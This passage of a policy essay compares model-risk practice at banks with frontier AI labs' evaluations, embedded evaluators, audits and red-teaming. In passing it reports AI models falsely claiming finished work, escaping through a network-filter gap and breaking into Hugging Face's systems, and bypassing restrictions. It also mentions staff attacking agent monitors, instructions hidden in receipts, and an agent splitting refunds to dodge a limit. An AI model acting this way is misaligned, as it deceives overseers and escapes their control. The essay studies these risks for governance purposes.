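It is less obvious who should run these tests. Under the three lines of defence, the card department would own the agent and an independent unit would challenge it. Hsu doubts that this division applies neatly to AI, and asks when evaluations and red-teaming need to be independent. Here they should probably be independent, at least for the first two claims, because a card department that writes its own test could fill it with easy disputes. The vendor may know more than anyone about how the model behaves, but it isn't part of any of the three lines.

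### What the vendor can tell the bank

The Federal Reserve considers it sound practice for a bank to understand the design, development data and performance of an ordinary model it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. SR 26-2 does not apply this advice to generative AI, and a frontier laboratory is unlikely to share enough information for a bank to follow it.

The bank can instead read the model's system card, which usually covers whether the model has reached a threshold for dangerous abilities and how it behaved in the laboratory's conduct tests. If the laboratory reports that the model sometimes claims to have finished work that it hasn't done, the bank knows to check the agent's records for this. But the laboratory tested the model with its own instructions and tools, so the bank can't use the laboratory's failure rates as estimates for card disputes. The tests for dangerous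 abilities, such as helping to build a weapon, don't measure how well the model handles refunds.

A system card can also go out of date if the vendor updates the model. Suppose an update raises the agent's error rate from 3% to 6%, which adds 60 wrong decisions a day, and employees check 50 random decisions daily. On average, they would find one or two mistakes a day before the update and three afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. After five days, they would have roughly a 75% chance of detecting the change, if they accept a false alarm no more than 5% of the time. By then the agent would have made about 300 extra mistakes. The bank would do better to require notice of updates in its contract and repeat its 1,000-case test before accepting one.

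The rules for dealing with vendors may soon change too. In September the agencies proposed new guidance on managing third-party risk (Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026)), and in November they extended the comment period.

### The claims nobody tests

Even if everyone does the tests in the table, some important claims could go unchecked, including the claim that a model that behaves well in the laboratory will also do so in the bank. The vendor has the skills to test this but has never seen the bank's system, and the bank's staff probably lack those skills. Independent evaluators such as METR could help, but they have few staff and concentrate on much larger dangers than a false note about a refund.

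Another is that the agent treats merchants fairly. When a bank refunds a customer, it can often recover the money from the merchant through the card network, so an agent that refunds too readily would please customers and cost the bank very little. If it wrongly ruled against merchants in 1% of the 500,000 disputes a year, at $80 each, they would lose $400,000. They can contest these decisions, but a small shop may not think $80 is worth the trouble. The validator is watching the bank's losses and the responsible-AI reviewer is thinking mainly of its customers, so both might miss this.

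There may also be no one checking whether many banks' agents would fail together. If ten banks build their agents on the same model, a faint instruction that works on one bank's agent may work on the other nine. Each bank tests only its own agent, and the vendor may not know how its customers have set up their agents. An examiner who visits several of these banks could more easily notice the pattern, but the OCC tells its examiners to judge each bank by its own size, complexity and risks.

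## Which methods can one group take from another?

A method that works in one profession may depend on something that another lacks. For example, a trading desk can backtest its VaR model because the model makes a forecast every day and the result is known a day later. Before borrowing a method, a group needs to know what problem the method solves in its original field, what conditions it requires, whether the new setting meets them, and whether anyone has tried it there.

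| Method | What it needs | Does the new setting provide it? | Has anyone tried it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From banks to laboratories** | | | |
| Full inventory | A rule for what counts as one model | Yes, with some adjustment | Partly |
| Ranking by consequence | Knowledge of what each model can reach | Yes | Partly |
| Review with power to refuse | Managers who cannot easily overrule it | Rarely | Yes, at board level |
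| Internal audit | Direct access to the board | Yes, if the company allows it | Little public evidence |
| Assessment of combined risk | A common scale for different risks | Only in part | Mostly in theory |
| Resident examiners | Legal powers | No | Yes, without the powers |
| **From laboratories to banks and responsible-AI teams** | | | |
| Tests of full ability | Skilled testers and an isolated copy | For agents, though scorecards don't need it | Little public evidence |
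| Red-teaming | Freedom to attack the system | Yes | Yes |
| Safety cases | A specific claim and a critical reader | Yes, for the most important systems | Yes, in health software |
| Published incident reviews | Little to fear from publishing | Not in banks | Only in anonymous form |
| **From responsible-AI teams to both** | | | |
| Consultation | People who can judge the question | Yes for values, less so for probabilities | Yes, in experiments |
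| Appeals | A mistake that someone can notice and reverse | Often, but not after a catastrophe | Partly |

### Murray's case for borrowing

In *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Malcolm Murray of the nonprofit SaferAI argues that AI developers are wasting time by reinventing what older industries already know. He complains that they rename familiar work, calling risk assessment "red-teaming" or "evaluations". This is confusing but fairly harmless. A more serious problem is that engineers tend to start from the technology instead of working out how a harm would happen. They may then underestimate a risk by ignoring what a malicious person wants, or overestimate it by ignoring the obstacles that society puts in the way.

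Murray accepts that AI risk has four traits that no other single field combines. It changes quickly, often involves an adversary, covers many kinds of harm, and does much of its harm to society instead of the company. Murray proposes borrowing from a different field for each trait. Laboratories could adopt finance's practice of giving each type of risk one owner and having the owners meet regularly as a committee. They could borrow a method from cybersecurity for analysing the attacker's strength separately from the defences. They could also use both internal and external auditors, as large companies do, and weigh several kinds of harm and evidence together, as environmental assessors do.

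Splitting the problem this way is useful, but a method chosen for one trait may fail because of another. A bank's risk committee can respond quickly to a trading loss because the loss appears in the accounts within a day. A laboratory's committee could meet just as often and still have no such figure to look at. Murray also expects little help from industries where technology changes slowly, such as nuclear power. That seems too strict, since OpenAI has started to use safety cases, which nuclear engineers have written for decades.

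SaferAI has also adapted principles from other high-risk industries into 65 weighted criteria, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used to assess the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for them. Assessors can use such criteria to find gaps in what a company has promised, but checking whether it keeps its promises requires access to the company.

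### What laboratories could take from a model risk unit

Banks keep an inventory of their models because a validator cannot check a model that nobody has reported. Laboratories have a similar problem with models that only their own staff use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before then, for instance by corrupting the model that will replace it. Apollo Research argues that tests just before release could not have prevented the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

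To keep an inventory of its models, a laboratory would have to decide what counts as one model. A single training run can produce hundreds of saved versions, and a separate entry for each would give reviewers too many to check. The laboratory could list each family of versions once, record who can use it and which systems it can reach, and review the entry whenever the models' abilities or access change substantially.

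METR has tried something close to this from outside the companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whole companies and plans to do so periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model. But the companies chose to take part and supplied the information, so a model missing from a company's own records would probably be missing from METR's review too.

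AI laboratories should find it easy to adopt banks' practice of ranking models partly by the consequences of their use. Laboratories now rank models mainly by ability. Suppose a laboratory has a very capable chatbot that can only write text and a weaker agent that can edit the software used to train the next model. The agent may well deserve the stricter review. The laboratory would not need new science to rank models this way, because its staff already know which systems each model can reach.

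A validator's power to withhold approval is harder to copy, because safety staff at laboratories usually only advise. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but the committee's members are not there every day and rely on staff to tell them about problems. A laboratory could also let a review team refuse a model unless a named executive overrules the team in writing and sends the board a copy. Reviewers may still approve a faulty model, as they did in the London Whale case, but if they refused one, the written record would make it difficult for an executive to claim later that nobody had objected.

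Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has proposed that AI companies adopt the three lines of defence, including internal auditors who check the other two lines. In a 2023 paper, he argued that internal audit is the part frontier developers most obviously need to add. Senior managers normally control what a board hears about risk, so the board may not learn that a safeguard is weak until it fails. Auditors who report directly to the board can warn it sooner, and worried employees can take their concerns to them.

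Schuett accepts that auditors could slow the company down, grow too close to its managers or lack the skill to recognise bad practice. Lack of skill is a difficulty, because few auditors understand large language models. But some failures are quite simple, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. An auditor who asked every month for proof that the classifiers covered everything they should might have found the gap much earlier, without knowing how a neural network works.

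Finding subtler faults takes specialists. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times. An internal audit team could commission this kind of test every year, so that testing did not depend on an outside group having time.

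Banks also try to assess the combined risk of all their models. Suppose a laboratory accepts a 0.5% yearly chance of a serious accident from each of 12 systems. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious accident in a year is about 5.8% (1 − 0.995¹²). The laboratory might have rejected that total if asked about it.

Systems built on the same model are not independent. Nagaraj and Lee find in their mathematical model that adding more agents never reduces the risk they share. Separating the agents can stop a fault from spreading between them, but only preventing the fault or depending less on that one model reduces the shared risk. A laboratory could apply this by using different models to write code, review it and monitor the agent that runs it. Adding up the risks from different kinds of danger is harder, because nobody has a reliable scale for comparing a leak of confidential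 files with help for someone building a weapon.

### Resident examiners at Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest US banks have regulators working inside them all year. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this practice as a precedent when he promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants the public to be able to judge its decisions, but some of the evidence would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets if published. Evaluators can look at that evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

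In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and about the same access as its own risk assessors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, but Anthropic decides what belongs in each category.

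METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much this can matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable worry, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might increase the danger METR was assessing. METR was allowed to say that the redactions mattered and to list much of what was missing, but readers still had to trust its judgement on the central evidence.

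Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme OpenAI announced in November is much narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, but welcomes the programme overall because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

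Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its assessors do not have access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each of them, decides whether they can see more than the agreed material, and may ask them to remove non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public knows least about. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and Transluce can tell the public what OpenAI refused to show it.

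Outside assessors may also be unable to talk freely with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with anyone the company has not already approved. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

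The law gives a bank examiner a very different position.

| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company lets them in | Federal law | Its own promise | A six-week agreement |
| What they can see | All the bank's affairs | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | A few models, with selected tests and records |
| Questioning staff | Under oath if necessary | Staff need not answer by law | Staff need not answer by law |
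| If someone obstructs them | A crime, with up to five years in prison | They can say so publicly | They can complain to the board committee and say so publicly |
| Power over the company | Their agency can issue orders and fines, and remove executives | None | None |
| Who pays | Banks, through compulsory fees to the OCC | METR takes no payment | OpenAI covers computing and workspace only |
| What the public can read | Very little, because examination reports are confidential | Findings, apart from redactions | Findings on released models, apart from redactions |

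Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, attacks Amodei's comparison on nearly every point. The strongest objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, so METR has to stay on reasonable terms with the company, whereas an examiner can ask for an embarrassing document without worrying about being asked to leave. METR would probably agree with part of this criticism, since it once wrote that it had not intended to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability".

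Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence. According to its own *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it free use of their models, which can be worth a lot of money. Some of METR's funding also comes indirectly from investors in Anthropic. Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), admits that pooled or government money would be better.

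An evaluation can be sound even when the company being examined pays for it. Banks fund their regulator, the OCC, but cannot refuse to pay because they dislike a report. A bank can change its regulator by changing its charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007, but it cannot operate without a regulator. A compulsory fee on all large AI developers, paid into a fund they do not control, would give evaluators much the same protection.

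The complaint about staffing is weaker. Gyges notes that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. But in 2012 JPMorgan had around 260,000 employees and dozens of resident OCC examiners, so each examiner also had thousands of employees to oversee. Examiners can manage this because the bank's own validators and auditors have already done most of the checking and recorded it. A laboratory without an internal audit function gives outside reviewers much less to work with, which is another argument for Schuett's proposal.

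Legal powers also do little good if nobody uses them. The OCC's examiners had every power in the table when traders in JPMorgan's London office were building up their positions, but they missed the warnings they received. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The public learned of them only afterwards, because bank supervision is secret. METR can at least warn the public, and a laboratory that cares about its reputation may respond. A better arrangement would probably have evaluators publish what they can and give the full evidence to an agency that can act on it. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

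### Auditors under the White House accord and Illinois law

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted a broader duty to use outside auditors in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. In December the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. By 31 January 2027, each must also set up an independent committee to review its compliance with the accord, and the companies must have standards for their internal controls.

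This structure looks rather like a bank's, with a risk team, an auditor and a board committee. But the auditors may be in place a month before the standards for the controls they are supposed to check. Nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls should monitor, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on the meeting, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). A company could therefore hire a respected auditor and give it very little to check. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord also has no penalties for missing a deadline.

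The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois's new law is the first to require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year, starting in 2028. Unlike a voluntary programme, the law does not let a company simply withdraw if an audit goes badly.

The audits could still fall short because they lack a common standard. When accountants audit a bank, they compare its accounts with detailed rules that apply to every bank. Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, so a developer that promises little may get a cleaner report than one that promises a lot. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that nobody can compare evaluators' results if their methods are inconsistent, EconoTimes reports. Illinois and the companies have about a year to agree on what the auditors will check.

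### What laboratories can offer

Frontier evaluators try to draw out a model's full ability because a weak test may miss something dangerous. A bank would gain nothing by doing this to a credit scorecard, since anyone can read its three numbers and see everything it can do. The method is more useful for an agent. Suppose the bank's card-dispute agent can refund up to $500 without a person's approval. Testers could put a copy in an isolated system, tell it to get $10,000 to one customer and let it try many times. If the copy succeeds by making 20 refunds of $500 each, the bank will know that it also needs a limit per customer.

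Such a test would have to cover the whole agent, both the model and the software around it, because, as Solaiman notes, better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The bank may also need the vendor's help, because a model with its usual safeguards could refuse the test tasks.

A responsible-AI reviewer could use the same idea to test whether a chatbot can guess a customer's nationality from a few messages. If it guesses correctly for 70 customers out of 100, when chance would give 20, it has information it could use against them. The reviewer would then need a separate test to see whether it uses that information against them.

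Red-teaming is already common outside AI laboratories. Since 2025, EU law has required the most important financial firms to let testers imitate real attackers at least every three years. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, about 2,200 people attacked chatbots from several companies in exercises that covered bias as well as security. Banks would mainly need to extend the practice from their computer systems to their models' outputs and actions.

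A validator can't read a red team's success rate as a default rate. If a red team fools the agent in 60 of 300 attempts, that doesn't mean 20% of real disputes will go wrong, because the testers were looking for weak points and most customers are honest. A dishonest merchant who learns the best trick could also succeed nearly every time, so the list of tricks is more useful than the percentage.

Validation reports often follow standard headings whether or not these lead to the decision the bank has to make. A safety case could help with this. Someone writing one for the card-dispute agent would start with a claim, such as that the agent can make refunds of up to $500 without approval. They would then have to connect the vendor's tests to the bank's records, and would probably notice that nobody had tested whether the agent behaves in the bank as it does in the laboratory. Britain's health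 service already requires makers of health software to write a safety case about harm to patients, so the method can work for products that affect individuals. Safety cases take too long to write for all 2,500 models at a very large bank, but might be worth writing for a few powerful agents.

Published incident reviews may be the most useful thing laboratories have produced in 2026, because others can learn from Anthropic's and AISI's accounts of the testing incidents. Banks have good reasons not to publish such reviews. A frank account could lead to lawsuits or frighten depositors, and banks are not allowed to disclose what their examiners have told them. But they already share anonymous records of operational losses through ORX, an association founded in 2002. If they shared AI agent incidents the same way, a bank that discovered a hidden instruction in a merchant's receipt could warn others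 whose agents use the same model. Responsible-AI researchers have had a public AI Incident Database since 2020, but it relies heavily on news reports, so it misses most of what companies do not disclose.

### Consultation and appeals

A bank could easily consult outsiders more often, as responsible-AI reviewers do. If it had talked to a few shopkeepers before launching the card-dispute agent, it would probably have heard that small merchants often find it too much trouble to contest an $80 refund.

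Laboratories have a harder time consulting the people affected, because a frontier model can affect almost anyone. They have tried asking samples of the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model to follow the results. This method suits questions about values, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in politics. The public cannot estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, but people can say how much risk they would accept in return for better medicine or cheaper software. Laboratories currently make most of that decision for them. A sample of Americans also leaves out most of the people who would be harmed if a model helped someone start a pandemic.

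Appeals would help AI laboratories as well as lenders, because both wrongly turn some people away. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million questions a day, and 1,000 of them are attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that blocks 95% of the dangerous questions and only 0.1% of the rest would stop 950 dangerous questions and about 10,000 innocent ones. More than nine in ten blocked questions would be innocent, and some would come from biologists who need the answer for their work.

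A borrower who is refused a loan can ask for the main reasons and correct any mistakes. A frontier AI laboratory cannot be as open, because a detailed explanation of why it blocked a question would also help an attacker rephrase it. The laboratory could instead verify a biologist's identity and employer, then allow questions about their field. This would help people at well-known universities more than independent researchers, so a responsible-AI reviewer would want to check who gets turned away.

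### What does not transfer

Backtesting fails for events that have never happened. Suppose one researcher thinks the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and another thinks it is 1 in 50. The first would put the chance of ten years without a catastrophe at 99%, and the second would put it at 82%. If ten years pass without one, they will have almost no more reason to agree than before.

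AI labs can count less serious incidents, such as agents bypassing a restriction, much as airlines study near misses. This is worth doing, but the count predicts disasters only if these incidents and disasters have the same causes. The count could also fall just because models stopped mentioning their shortcuts, as in Google's accidental experiment.

Banks set many of their limits from measured losses, which laboratories cannot do. If a bank earns *g* from a borrower who repays and loses *l* on one who defaults, lending breaks even when the chance of default is

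*g* / (*g* + *l*)

A gain of $87 and a loss of $1,000 give the 8% cut-off used for the credit card scorecard. If losses rose to $1,500, the bank would lower the cut-off to about 5.5%. A laboratory's threshold describes an ability, and nobody has measured how much harm to expect once a model has it. The laboratory can therefore learn little from experience about whether its threshold is too high or too low. It could attach a dollar figure to the threshold to make it resemble a bank's limit, but the figure would be a guess. A bank would be wrong to replace its loss estimates with labels like "High" and "Critical", because it would discard evidence that laboratories lack.

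A bank's practice of giving each finding a deadline for repair works better for the software and permissions around a large language model than for the model itself. The Risk.net article *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math* observes that when a VaR model fails a backtest, risk managers can trace the fault to a part, such as an out-of-date series of prices, and fix it. Faults in a large language model are harder to trace to one part. Developers can retrain a model that gives bad answers, but they may not know why the bad answers stopped or whether the change has caused a new problem elsewhere.

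Banks can also hold more capital against a model they do not fully trust, so that they survive if it is wrong. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent, because no reserve of money can undo an irreversible harm. They replace capital with containment, which means limiting what an agent can do. A laboratory that doubts an agent therefore has to remove some of its access and will usually get less work out of it, whereas a bank can set aside another $50m against a mortgage model it doubts and carry on lending.

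## Where do disagreements about scope stop the groups from cooperating?

People borrow methods more easily from colleagues they already work with. Responsible-AI teams take much of their thinking from AI ethics, and two studies look at how much researchers in that field have in common with AI safety researchers.

### How far apart the research fields are

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted them by counting safety and ethics keywords, then mapped who had written with whom. Only 9.5% of the papers used both kinds of keyword.

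Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics research. The separate figures for each field imply about 277 collaborations among safety researchers and 214 among ethics researchers for every 100 between the two groups. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of all collaborations would have been between the two groups.

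Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers are less connected through co-authors than chance would produce. Five steps along a chain of co-authors connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% by chance. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest chains between the two fields. The divide explains only a little of this concentration, because the whole network depends on a few well-connected people. When the field labels were shuffled at random, the figure was still 52.9%.

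The camps are also less distinct than these figures suggest, since 51% of the authors used keywords from both lists. The study leaves out preprints, where frontier researchers publish much of their work.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared research on AI ethics and AI safety. One of them read the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers and labelled the risks and remedies in each. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque models and unreliable benchmarks, but often for different reasons. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that someone can be held accountable for a failure, while safety researchers want them in order to prevent it. Ethics researchers often consult the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. The two fields' papers have become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers, though AI writing tools may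 also be making everyone's prose more similar.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of handling the divide: attacking the other side, ignoring it, dividing up the work, and looking for problems to solve together. Dividing the work avoids conflict, but if one side takes fairness and the other takes alignment, neither may work on a problem that involves both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour working on shared problems, but they deliberately set aside conflicts in which one side can gain only if the other loses, which are probably the hardest to resolve.

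Neither study covers bank staff. Co-authorship would be a poor way to study validators because their reports are confidential. The bank surveys by ProSight and RMA cover staffing, inventories and tests, but not how often validators work with either research field.

### Does worry about catastrophe take resources from present harm?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the angry response from other researchers, who thought the letter neglected harm that AI companies were already causing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

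The argument has three premises: money, expert time and public attention are limited; work on catastrophic risk gets more of them than it should; and whatever it gets would otherwise have gone to work on present harm.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the third premise as it applies to public attention. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Participants were much more worried about immediate harm than about extinction, and the catastrophe headlines did not displace that worry. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites this result to argue that claims of distraction are usually false.

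This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show how organisations spend money. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but an inspector can't spend the same hour on both. Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risk does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems, according to the University of Zurich. People working on bias did lose a government partner when Britain's AI Security Institute changed its name and priorities, though concern about catastrophe was only part of the reason.

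Bristow and colleagues also report the opposite complaint, from some frontier researchers who think that anyone working only on present harm is rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. That comparison assumes a catastrophe is coming, which is the point in dispute.

### Are ordinary controls useless against a catastrophe?

Someone who fears an uncontrollable AI may see inventories, access limits and repair deadlines as a waste of time. These controls were designed for systems that don't resist and for losses a company can survive. Both assumptions could fail in a catastrophe.

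The best reply is that a dangerous model may still need an ordinary mistake to cause harm. An agent can't misuse a password it never received, whatever its aims, and the OpenAI model that escaped in September 2026 needed a gap in a network filter to get out.

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized banks reviewed their own AI agents after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations. Some now separate agents from critical systems and limit the credentials they receive. One source said banks were also limiting how long an agent can run and making plans to continue operating if they have to shut one down.

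These familiar controls would help against a misaligned agent as well as a badly programmed one. They are weaker against a model that can find unknown flaws in the software enforcing them, and they do nothing to stop a stranger from using a model to design a pathogen. A frontier researcher can therefore accept them without giving up any concern about catastrophe.

### Should a firm answer only for its own losses?

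Bank directors look after other people's money. They can estimate a faulty model's losses to the bank much better than its harm to the rest of the world. A director might therefore say that elected governments should decide what the bank owes to outsiders, and that the bank should obey the law and otherwise protect itself.

US supervisors have moved towards this view. The OCC and FDIC proposed a new definition of unsafe practices that focuses more sharply on material financial risks. The *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (October 2025)* from the law firm Gibson Dunn says this change could "significantly reduce" the number of matters requiring attention, a type of supervisory finding.

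The argument works only if the law makes a firm pay for the harm it causes. But victims may be unable to prove which model harmed them, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the bank could pay. A defender could fairly reply that governments should settle who pays, through a levy or stricter liability, but until they do, the director still has to decide what to do about a known danger that no law covers.

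### Does one broad word hide trade-offs?

People who agree that AI should be "safe" can sign the same document without deciding whose safety comes first. Wang gives the example of US limits on selling advanced chips to China, which supporters can present as a safety measure because they slow the spread of powerful AI. But the limits may also increase the risk of catastrophe by worsening relations between the two countries. Calling the policy "safety" makes this risk easy to overlook.

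Suppose a vendor tightens a chatbot's filter, and the share of dangerous requests that get through falls from 5% to 1%. The share of harmless requests that the filter blocks rises from 0.1% to 0.2% for fluent English writers, and from 0.1% to 2% for people still learning English. The vendor announces that the chatbot is safer. A frontier researcher would probably agree, but a responsible-AI reviewer would want to know why the filter blocks learners' harmless requests ten times as often as fluent writers'.

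A narrow definition also has a drawback. Bristow and colleagues point out that if "safety" means only preventing extinction, then police software that wrongly identifies an innocent person is apparently not a safety problem, even for that person. Wang quotes a similar point from Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, who asked in 2023 whether an explicit deepfake from an abusive partner was not "existential" for the woman it threatened.

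A company can keep using "safety" in the broad sense if it also reports each effect separately. Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks that test both whether a model resists manipulation and whether it treats groups fairly. The vendor in the example would then have to publish both sets of figures, though someone would still have to decide which result to prioritize.

### What a shared glossary could fix

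Some of these disputes would end if people defined their terms. Others would simply become clearer.

| Disagreement | What it is about | What could settle it | Cost of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does "misuse" mean a wrong application or a malicious user? | Words | A glossary | Vendor documents that answer another question, and repeated tests |
| Will an agent work against the people who run it? | Evidence | Tests that both sides accept in advance | Tests that nobody runs |
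| Should a company reduce total harm or protect the worst-off first? | Values | A decision by someone with authority | Reviews that reach opposite verdicts |
| Who repairs a fault that mostly hurts outsiders? | Who pays | A contract, levy or law | Findings without an owner |

The groups can use the same word for different risks. Suppose a bank asks a vendor whether it has tested its model for misuse, and the vendor truthfully says yes and attaches its tests for weapons and hacking. The bank wanted to know whether staff might rely on the model for tasks it does badly, which those tests don't cover. The Daily Record (2026) reports that examiners have been asking how banks oversee AI vendors and subcontractors, but have not yet prescribed what banks should do. A bank could easily file the vendor's document and think it had an answer. It would learn more by asking how many of 1,000 past card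 disputes the model decided correctly.

Teams can also repeat each other's work when they use different names for the same test. Suppose the security team hides instructions in 200 merchants' receipts and calls this a penetration test. The validators then run the same 200 cases as a robustness test, and the responsible-AI team runs them again as red-teaming. After 600 runs, the bank knows little more than it did after 200. With a shared list of tests, two of the teams could have run different ones.

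Bristow and colleagues think the deepest disagreement between the two research camps is over how likely an uncontrollable AI is. Explaining AI safety concepts might narrow it a little. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with these concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. But this doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn them.

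When teams disagree about scope, each may leave a test to someone else. A validator who thinks deception is far-fetched won't test whether an agent invents refund records, and neither will a frontier researcher who thinks such records are too trivial to study. They could still agree to run the test and say beforehand what result would change their minds.

Two reviewers could agree on every fact and definition and still write opposite recommendations because their values differ. Suppose a bank can afford only one of two repairs. One would save 300,000 customers $10 each, or $3m in total, and the other would save 200 poor customers $10,000 each, or $2m in total. A reviewer who adds up the dollars would choose the first, while one who gives priority to the worst-off would choose the second. Bristow and colleagues see roughly this difference between the safety and ethics camps.

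Cooperation can be harder when one group finds flaws in software and another has to fix them, as Project Glasswing illustrates. In this project, Anthropic lets selected organisations use its Mythos models to find flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, covers a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use. Volunteers maintain much of this code. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

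Security specialist Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic replies that the usual 90-day repair period had barely begun and that it may have overlooked some repairs. It withheld the details because attackers could use them before users had updated their software. Even so, companies using another Claude model had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies repairing their own code.

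### Cyber risk as common ground

A bank, its customers and an AI laboratory can all lose if someone uses a model to rob the bank. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. The Reuters report *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) mentions the attack and describes how bank supervisors are responding to such risks.

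Banks and laboratories had begun to cooperate six months earlier. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the named launch partners. At first a nondisclosure agreement kept the findings inside the programme, so JPMorgan could not freely warn a small bank if it found a flaw in software they both used.

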